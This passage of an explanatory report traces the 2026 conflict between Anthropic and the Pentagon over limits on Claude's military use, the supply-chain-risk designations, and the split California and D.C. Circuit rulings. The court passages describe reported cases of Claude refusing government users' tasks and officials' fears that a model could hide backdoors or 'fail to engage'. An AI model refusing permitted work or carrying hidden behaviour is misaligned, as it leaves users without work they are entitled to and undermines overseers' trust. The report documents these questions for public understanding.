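The published paragraphs support the claim in only one place, a sentence on verification and testing that cites DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, with its date of 25 January 2023. The sentence on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. The surveillance paragraph names the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but those years are part of the statutes' names. Congress has amended both many times, and either side is unlikely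 to have meant to restore the original versions.

The date matters most for rules that the executive branch can change on its own. Congress would have to amend the surveillance statutes, but a president can replace Executive Order 12333, the order on intelligence work that the contract cites, and the Pentagon can rewrite its directives. Seven weeks before OpenAI signed, Hegseth listed "test and evaluation" among the areas where he wanted to eliminate "blockers". He did not name Directive 3000.09, but its testing requirement is the kind of rule that officials could push to loosen.

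Even a clear date would fix only the text of a law. Government lawyers could still reinterpret that text, and OpenAI would have to find out about the new interpretation and contest it. The two sides can also amend the contract by agreement, as they did within days of signing it. OpenAI strengthened its limits that time, but a supplier under pressure could accept weaker ones. If an unpublished part of the contract does fix the date for human control and surveillance, OpenAI could settle much of the doubt by publishing that part.

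## The negotiations between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began while they were planning to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a site meant mostly for office work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in one of its two lawsuits, dates this demand to September 2025, four months before Hegseth extended it to all suppliers. The demand covered every version of Claude, as Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in the other lawsuit, in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The talks about GenAI.mil therefore also put the terms for classified networks in question.

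Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on "lethal autonomous warfare", the court record's term for the use of fully autonomous weapons. The government does not dispute this. Neither ban was new, and as far as Anthropic knew, the Pentagon had never objected to either before.

Much of the evidence about the next three months comes from emails between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator. The emails run from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026 and became public on 30 June. The main source for what people said in meetings is a sworn declaration by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. She had an interest in the outcome, but Michael, who also filed declarations, did not contradict her description of the talks.

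### Why Anthropic kept two limits

Anthropic opposed the use of Claude in autonomous weapons because, after training and testing the model, it believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. In his public statement of 26 February, Amodei added that such weapons cannot be relied on to show the judgement of professional soldiers, and that the guardrails they need "don't exist today". Anthropic said it had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make these systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted. The offer suggests that Anthropic would have reconsidered this limit as the technology improved.

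Anthropic gave two reasons for the limit on surveillance. The first, a technical one, was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, so an official acting in good faith could end up violating laws that protect civil liberties. The second was that, as Amodei told Michael, AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

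Better engineering would help with the first problem but could make the second worse, because a more capable model makes it easier to analyse a whole population legally. The second limit was therefore likely to last until Congress changed the law. It also conflicted more directly with the Pentagon's demand, because a promise to use Claude only lawfully does not address Anthropic's concern if the law has fallen behind the technology.

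In an email on 15 January, Amodei wrote that both limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic also took the position that giving them up would "contradict our deeply held values". The company may well have meant both. Still, a manufacturer that warns of a product's weaknesses usually lets the customer decide whether to accept them, whereas Anthropic wanted a contract that took this decision away from the Pentagon.

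### The emails and the public argument

Michael objected to a supplier setting such limits at all. In one email he asked Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases". According to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026), he also called Anthropic's position "just not workable", rejected a distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, and wrote of "one more chance to align on core principles".

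Anthropic had reduced its list of prohibited uses to two, which it considered a narrow exception. This did not settle the matter because, for the Pentagon, even one prohibition beyond the law gave a company a say in military decisions. In *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official leading the war*, Lazarus (2026) reported that Michael had warned that no private company should be able to dictate the military's options and had accused Amodei of having a "God complex".

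By January, both sides were also arguing in public. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars", a remark that news reports connected to the talks with Anthropic. In an essay that month, Amodei called for a "hard line" against the abuse of AI within democracies and warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". In February, Michael complained to reporters that an AI company could not sell to the department and then stop it from doing "Department of War things". Amodei discussed the risks of surveillance and autonomous weapons with the New York Times on 12 February. In their emails, Michael and Amodei both worried about the "noise", and Amodei objected to what senior officials were saying.

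The private talks were much calmer. Heck testified that they "remained cordial and amicable" through 27 February, and Michael did not dispute this in court. Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces a message Amodei sent Michael late on Sunday, 15 February, saying that some of Anthropic's intent might have been lost in the exchanges over legal wording. The two sides were still working on the text of a contract at that point, twelve days before the break. Amodei also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

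### The deadline of 27 February

Amodei and Heck met Hegseth on 24 February. According to Heck, whose account the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He did not say that Claude was insecure or that anyone had compromised it.

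Hegseth ended the meeting by giving Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to military systems and the second implies that its product is essential to them.

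Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. As far as the company knew, the two limits had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. But he wrote that some uses of AI can undermine democratic values or are beyond what current technology can do safely, and that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's terms.

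At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. He accused the company of trying to make the Pentagon obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help.

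A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. He wrote that Anthropic's real aim was to seize "veto power" over the military's operational decisions. He also said that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, so the military would continue using a product from a company he had just called a risk to national security. OpenAI agreed the same day to supply models for classified networks.

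### "Very close" on 4 March

Amodei and Michael kept negotiating after these announcements. On the morning of 4 March, Michael thanked Amodei for quickly sending a new draft, said he had reviewed the matter with the Pentagon's lawyers, and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He apparently attached revised contract language and hoped it would work because he was running out of time.

Yet two days earlier, Michael had approved a memorandum that called Anthropic "hostile" and an "unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth used this memorandum to justify the formal designation, dated 3 March. Anthropic received notice of the designation on 4 March, after Michael's hopeful email.

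Judge Lin had difficulty reconciling the email with the memorandum. In her view, one part of the government was negotiating a contract while another was preparing a public punishment, and the Pentagon might plausibly have made a quiet deal afterwards. The government argued that it would not have continued the talks if it had been punishing Anthropic for its public statements. The email is good evidence that Michael still thought a contract was possible, but weaker evidence that the Pentagon was about to accept the two limits, because "very close" does not show which side had made concessions.

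The Information may have made agreement harder that same day by publishing what it said was a memo Amodei had sent to employees on 27 February, hours after the break. In it he dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's new agreement as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying. The government later cited the article in court, but it cannot have prompted Hegseth's formal decision, which he had made a day before it was published.

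### What Michael held against Anthropic

In the memorandum of 2 March, Michael argued that a contract dispute had become a security threat because Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, claimed an "approval role" in operations, become hostile in the press, and questioned a military use of its technology. Anthropic clearly did insist on stricter terms, but the other complaints are more doubtful.

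Michael traced the "approval role" to a negotiating meeting on 4 December. In a declaration of 24 March, he said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon that it would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of the two bans. Anthropic denies ever asking for an approval role. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy, and she described the remark Michael reported as an offer to allow exceptions.

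Both sides could be describing the same conversation. If Anthropic offered to grant exceptions on request, it was loosening its ban but also asking commanders to get a company's permission, perhaps during an attack. A commander could reasonably prefer a fixed rule, which at least makes clear in advance which tools are available. The claim that anyone at Anthropic proposed having commanders call for permission relies on Michael's declaration.

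The complaint about a questioned operation has even less support. Michael said that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had questioned whether it was proper to use Claude in an operation. The executive was talking to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. The administrative record does not show whether the concern was Claude's competence, the operation's legality or morality, or something else. Michael did not identify any attempt by Anthropic to stop the use. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the announcements of 27 February that Anthropic did not object to the use, which the government does not dispute.

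Michael could still have found the question alarming. An army wants to know before an operation starts whether its supplier will support it. Gairola (2026) reported that Michael said on the "All-In" podcast on 6 March that he needed a "reliable, steady partner" for work on autonomy who would not "wig out in the middle". But asking how a customer has used a product is very different from withdrawing it, and a supplier that cannot see the customer's prompts has few other ways to learn whether the customer is following the contract.

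Michael's charge of hostility in the press is partly right, since Amodei made his case in public during the talks. Hegseth and Michael did the same. The memorandum also accused Anthropic of "hostility in negotiations", which conflicts with Heck's undisputed testimony and with the tone of Michael's email two days later. None of the four complaints concerned a mission that the usage restrictions had blocked. The two sides disagreed mainly about what the Pentagon might want to do later and who would decide.

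### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

The two limits still allowed a great deal of military work. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays an Al Jazeera report that the US military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. This may be the operation that the Anthropic executive asked about. The later war with Iran is an unlikely candidate because Amodei had cleared up the matter with the Pentagon before the break.

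The military also used Claude in the Iran war, after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. Fortune (2026) reported in early March that this use was continuing while AI helped the armed forces quickly identify potential targets. Press accounts do not establish exactly what Claude did in either campaign, or which strikes it contributed to. By early October, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Palantir's Maven Smart System.

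Amodei discussed targeting in a June 2026 interview with Bloomberg. The interviewer asked about a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International says killed 156 people, including 120 children. Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike. If it had, he said, that kind of use would not have violated Anthropic's red lines.

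His answer follows from the limit, which covers only attacks made without a human decision. If Claude proposes a target and an officer approves it, a human has decided, even if the officer had little time to check the target. The limit therefore does not protect against bad intelligence or careless review. It also does not cap how many targets Claude may suggest in a day, and an officer who receives hundreds may approve them almost automatically.

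The limit on surveillance was also narrow. It protected only Americans, so it would not have stopped the Pentagon from using Claude to watch a foreign population. The terms Anthropic defended had allowed it to supply a model for at least one war and probably for the capture of a head of state, although Hegseth wrote that the company wanted a veto over the military's operational decisions.

### Michael's changing account

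Michael has described the problem with Anthropic differently since the talks ended. The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain* reports that he told CNBC in March that Claude models "pollute" the supply chain because they have a "different policy preference" built into them. He pointed to Anthropic's "constitution", the document that sets out the values the company wants Claude to have, and said soldiers could end up with ineffective weapons or body armour. This is an objection to how Anthropic trains its models, so removing two bans from a contract would not have addressed it.

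On 20 November 2026, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq, Michael returned to CNBC and blamed the company's terms of service. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him saying that Anthropic forbids the use of its software for "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". He argued that the Pentagon's supply chain consists of weapons developers, so a supplier that will not let them use its product is a risk to it. The quoted passages do not mention autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans.

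Michael's description is closer to Anthropic's standard policy for ordinary customers and does not match the two limits the company defended in the talks. The standard policy banned weapons design and, in its 2023 version, "battlefield management applications". Michael may have been thinking of defence contractors who use the commercial Claude under this policy. For them, a ban on weapons design would be a serious obstacle. But the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use for its contractors too, and Anthropic had agreed, apart from its two exceptions. If contractors still faced the wider bans in November, it was because the two sides had never signed the deal.

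## Blacklisting, compulsion and the court rulings

A government can respond to a supplier's refusal in many ways, from buying elsewhere to forcing the supplier to deliver. The Trump administration used or threatened almost all of them against Anthropic between 24 February and 3 March 2026. Two courts then reviewed different parts of this response. Judge Lin in California ruled for Anthropic in August, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the Pentagon in September.

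### From a lost contract to a boycott

The mildest response is to buy from another vendor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and Lawfare wrote that the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor". A company dropped in this way loses one customer but can still sell to all the others. Dropping Claude also required the Pentagon to get contractors such as Palantir to replace it.

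Trump's order of 27 February went further, banning every federal agency from using Claude. GSA and the government's personnel office acted on it that day. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and others followed within a week, although most of these agencies had no part in the dispute over weapons and surveillance. Lin observed in her reasons for a preliminary injunction, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, that the ban would even stop the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. Trump's post named no law authorising the ban.

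Hegseth's formal decision of 3 March rested on two statutes. The next day Anthropic received two letters, each designating it a supply-chain risk under one of them, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. One letter cited 10 U.S.C. § 3252 ("Section 3252"), which Congress passed after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to break into the Pentagon's classified networks. It covers the Pentagon's national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons. The other cited 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which covers information technology more broadly. Both laws also let the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products from subcontracts, so it can use either one against a model built into other companies' software.

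The two laws define the risk in similar but not identical words, and much of the litigation depended on the differences.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA (§ 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
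| Court that ruled | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

Hegseth's post on X threatened to bar defence contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, a far wider exclusion than either law provides. A contractor that used Claude only to answer its customers' questions would have had to choose between Claude and its defence contracts. Just Security's *What Hegseth’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn’t Mean* noted soon afterwards that there was no sign the Pentagon had put the ban into effect. The formal removal order, issued a week after the post, was narrower and covered contractors' work for the Pentagon.

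The threat still harmed Anthropic's business. The company said in its declarations that more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with doubts about working with it, and that one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. That loss would far exceed the $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon award, so a developer that can afford to lose a government contract may still be unable to afford the loss of all its customers that hold such contracts.

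### Compulsion under the Defense Production Act

On 24 February Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its two restrictions. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and fill them ahead of other orders. Wilful refusal is a crime. In 2020 the first Trump administration invoked the Act to order ventilators from the car maker General Motors, which was already preparing to build them.

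Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so no court has decided what the Act could require of an AI developer. The government would have had its strongest case if it had demanded the existing Claude Gov. The model's two restrictions were contract terms, so Anthropic could have supplied the same model without them and done no engineering work. But under the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders, a company may reject an order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could have replied that the policy was not a regular term because Anthropic had already rewritten it for the Pentagon.

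An order to retrain a model would be harder to justify. The same rules let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, and Anthropic has never sold a Claude trained to do whatever the law permits. The company would probably also argue that the First Amendment protects its choices about how the model answers. Even if the government won, it would have to rely on researchers who objected to the work, and it would struggle to tell deliberate resistance from ordinary training problems.

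Anthropic could not switch off the model the Pentagon already had, so the Pentagon could keep running it without compelling the company. Compulsion would have mattered for later models, which require the developer's skill and cooperation.

### Essential and dangerous at once

Hegseth's two threats implied that Anthropic was both essential and dangerous. Both can be true, because an army can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and a sudden refusal could do more harm as that dependence grows. But if the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would tamper with Claude, forcing the company to keep building it would have increased the danger. The threats make more sense together as pressure on Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses".

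The government's later dealings with Anthropic are also hard to reconcile with that fear. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, a programme to use its new Mythos model to defend computer systems. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies beforehand, and it later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei discussed possible collaboration on Mythos with senior White House officials. News reports around that time said the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model, and that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, whose chief information officer had ordered Anthropic's products off all the department's systems a month earlier.

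Michael defended the distinction in May, telling CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and patch weaknesses in software, Freedom Bunker reports. A government can reasonably want a company's help with cyber defence and still refuse to use its models in weapons. But in his memorandum of 2 March, Michael had warned that Anthropic's technology could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". Such flaws should worry officials at least as much in a model that searches their own software for weaknesses. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would work on such projects with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

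### Judge Lin's rulings in California

Anthropic sued the Pentagon and other agencies in California on 9 March over Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked all three while the case continued. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from changing suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. On 27 August Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment, meaning the undisputed facts were enough to decide the case without a trial.

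Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. To show retaliation, a company has to prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government then has to show that it would have acted the same way without the speech, not merely that it could have.

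Much of Lin's evidence came from the officials' own statements. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael wrote in his memorandum that the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" had raised the risk. Trump and Hegseth also announced the punishment on social media the day after Amodei published his refusal, before the Pentagon had made the formal findings.

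The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms privately. Lin rejected this for two reasons. First, the usage restrictions had been in place for two years, during which Anthropic received security clearances and praise, and nobody had called it untrustworthy before the dispute became public. Second, the government wrote in another filing that Anthropic might secretly alter a model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have spared the company. That reading goes a little too far, since the refusal itself could have made officials begin to fear secret changes, so Lin's first reason is the stronger one.

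The severity of the measures also affected which legal test Lin used. When the government acts as an ordinary customer, for example by ending a contract, courts give it more freedom to react to a contractor's speech. They weigh the contractor's right to speak against the government's interest in working efficiently. Lin declined to use this balancing test because the government had exercised sovereign power, though she thought Anthropic would also have won under that test. On this reasoning, a government that stops buying from an outspoken supplier is in a much stronger legal position than one that tries to cut the supplier off from other customers.

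Lin also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. The designation and the accompanying statements threatened Anthropic's reputation and its ability to do business, so the government should have given the company a chance to respond first. The government had shown no urgency that would justify skipping this step, and Hegseth had planned for the Pentagon to keep using Claude for up to six more months.

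Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition of a supply-chain risk under Section 3252. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that she concluded a company enforcing its contractual restrictions in good faith is not an "adversary". The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could reach into deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" AI models, whose inner workings are hard to inspect, which left only its distrust of the company.

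The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Before using Section 3252, the secretary must find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but nothing in the record describes any alternative the Pentagon considered. The department's rules also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Hegseth's officials relied on one from the chief information officer, together with Michael's memorandum. The Pentagon admitted making procedural errors, which Lin did not consider harmless.

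Anthropic lost on a few points. Lin rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for some agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. But she held that most of the other agencies had no legal authority to end their dealings with the company the way they did.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

Federal law requires challenges to FASCSA exclusions to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed a separate case there, also on 9 March. On 8 April, a three-judge panel refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. For the next five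 months, the Section 3252 designation was blocked while the FASCSA exclusion remained in force.

The two sides argued the case on 19 May. The government could no longer defend its original claim about a live "kill switch", but Judge Gregory Katsas thought this might not matter. He said the Pentagon would need a new model within three months and that "AI three months from now will be totally different", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the Pentagon's decision "a spectacular overreach".

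They split the same way on 25 September in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, upheld the exclusion in an opinion by Katsas. Henderson, appointed by George H. W. Bush, dissented.

The majority's argument relies on the word "manipulate". FASCSA covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product so as to deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate its function. In the majority's view, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design by deliberately training it to refuse some tasks, and thereby controls how others can use it. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas calling this a "certainty" rather than a mere risk. He accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions" but held that FASCSA concerns what a supplier does to a product, whatever its reasons.

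Anthropic had argued that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, because "otherwise manipulate" ends a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which describe hostile acts. The majority answered that the word does not always imply bad intent. The wording gives this reading some support, because Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words show that it had other threats in mind.

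To connect trained refusals to military danger, the majority cited cases in which Claude had refused tasks from government users. It also cited the disagreement over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation, which media reports in the record identify as the capture of Maduro. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the conclusion that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". In the majority's view, the Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

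This is the weakest part of the majority's reasoning on the facts. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the commercial Claude, Amodei had already cleared up the question about the overseas operation, and the two restrictions on military use existed only in contracts. But the majority was also concerned with future models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority considered Anthropic's control over training, and its theoretical ability to supply updates, sufficient. That concern is reasonable, because a developer that believes strongly in a restriction might well train it into its next model. But the Pentagon's tests of new models reduce the risk of a hidden refusal.

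The majority also rejected Anthropic's remaining objections. It treated procedural errors as harmless. It rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic that it was excluded and why, and had let the company contest the decision afterwards. It rejected the speech claim, holding that Anthropic was excluded for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for its advocacy on AI policy.

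Henderson thought the majority had read FASCSA far too broadly. In her view, Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that a contractor would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The Clearinghouse's summary wrongly states that she thought Anthropic met the definition of a supply-chain risk.

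Her warning is hard to dismiss because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. On the majority's reading, they all manipulate their products in the way FASCSA describes. If OpenAI's contract gives it the right to run its own classifiers on the Pentagon's cloud, that right would arguably count as manipulation too. The Pentagon still has to find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available, but it made both findings about Anthropic and the court accepted them. The trade association CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the result troubling for contractors in general.

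### Whether both rulings can stand

The courts interpreted different statutes, and their interpretations are compatible. Lin held that Anthropic is not an "adversary" under Section 3252. The D.C. Circuit held that the company is a "person" that "manipulates" its product under FASCSA, and noted that Section 3252 is narrower.

The rulings also covered different actions. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and a threatened boycott, which have little to do with protecting military systems. The D.C. Circuit considered only an exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. Officials could have threatened the boycott to punish Anthropic and still had a legitimate reason to remove Claude from military systems.

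But this cannot fully explain the disagreement over motive. Lin found that both the Section 3252 designation and the two social media posts were retaliatory. Hegseth made that designation on the same day as the FASCSA decision, and both courts traced the Pentagon's reasons largely to Michael's memorandum. Lin read the memorandum as a complaint about Anthropic's public statements, while the D.C. Circuit thought Anthropic was excluded for refusing a contract term. The memorandum supports both readings because Michael gave both reasons.

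The courts also disagree about the evidence of danger. Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would sabotage its model and called the Section 3252 designation arbitrary, while the D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for a security risk. They were partly answering different questions, since sabotage implies bad intent and the D.C. Circuit did not require it. But they also disagreed about the Pentagon's distrust, which Lin treated as a reaction to criticism and the D.C. Circuit accepted as a judgement about whether the product would work when needed.

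On due process, Lin required a chance to respond before the government acted, while the D.C. Circuit accepted one afterwards. The measures' different effects may partly explain why the rulings differ. Before anyone can correct a mistake, a boycott that reaches companies with no military work does more harm than an exclusion from one department's systems.

Neither decision overrides the other. Appeals from Lin's court go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, so she does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit. But the government, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observed, "only had to win once" to keep Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts. The California ruling still protects Anthropic's business outside the Pentagon.

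### The rehearing petition and the removal of Claude

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic criticised the panel for giving the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's ruling and precedents.

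The government opposed the petition on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. That argument is hard to accept because the panel's reading of "manipulate" could apply to almost any AI supplier. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November.

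Even a rehearing would not automatically bring Claude back, because the exclusion took effect before the panel ruled and the court has already refused once to suspend it. Lin's injunction in California is now permanent. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* found no further action there after the D.C. Circuit's decision. It advised contractors to keep treating the FASCSA exclusion as binding and to look for both direct and indirect uses of Anthropic's technology. A contractor may not know that a tool it bought from another company runs on Claude.

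The removal was slow. The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered it on 5 March, according to Lin, or 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), and gave the department up to 180 days, until early September. By early October, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

Michael gave a more qualified answer on 20 November, when CNBC asked him whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", he said, nor for "those things that they refuse to do". He did not rule out other uses, so some may have continued despite the ban or resumed since October.

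## How much "lawful" rules out

The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what it can do with a model like Claude, so a supplier doesn't need to add its own limits. That argument works only if the law forbids the uses people most fear and someone can enforce it.

### Why legality might be enough

Congress writes the surveillance statutes, and voters can replace its members but not a company's leaders. Statutes also apply to every tool, while a usage restriction binds only one developer's customers. If an agency needs a warrant to read someone's email, it also needs one to have a model read the email, whichever company built the model.

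The law also has stronger means of enforcement than a contract. Judges can exclude evidence or stop a programme, and prosecutors can charge officials with crimes. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, can demand classified files that no supplier would see.

These watchdogs have lost some of their independence. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. In September a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them. Trump also removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism surveillance, leaving it without a quorum.

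### Buying what police need a warrant for

The Fourth Amendment usually requires police to get a warrant before they search for evidence of a crime. But in two cases from the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for some records they share with a company, such as bank records and the phone numbers they dial. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. If courts applied it broadly, most of the data a phone collects would be unprotected, because a company nearly always stores a copy.

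The court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). It held that police conducted a search when they obtained seven days of records showing which cell sites a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. Such records reveal nearly all of a person's movements, and phone users cannot avoid creating them. They also exist for everyone, so police can reconstruct the past movements of someone they did not suspect at the time.

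The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026). Police investigating a robbery had obtained a warrant for Google's data on every phone within 150 metres of a credit union around the time of the crime. Google had logged users' locations about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. Six of the nine justices agreed that obtaining even two hours of Chatrie's data was a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that people do not give up their privacy by doing ordinary things on their phones. The court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

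In both cases, the government had ordered a company to hand over data. Neither ruling decides whether an agency needs a warrant to buy similar data from a willing seller. Data brokers sell such data, some of it gathered through phone apps, as commercially available information.

The Pentagon regularly buys personal data. *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT filed with a brief supporting Anthropic, describes several purchases. The Defense Intelligence Agency has bought location data from phones in the United States and stored it in a separate database. Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, a tool that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it and follow one of them elsewhere. Several Pentagon agencies have bought network records that can reveal which websites people visit.

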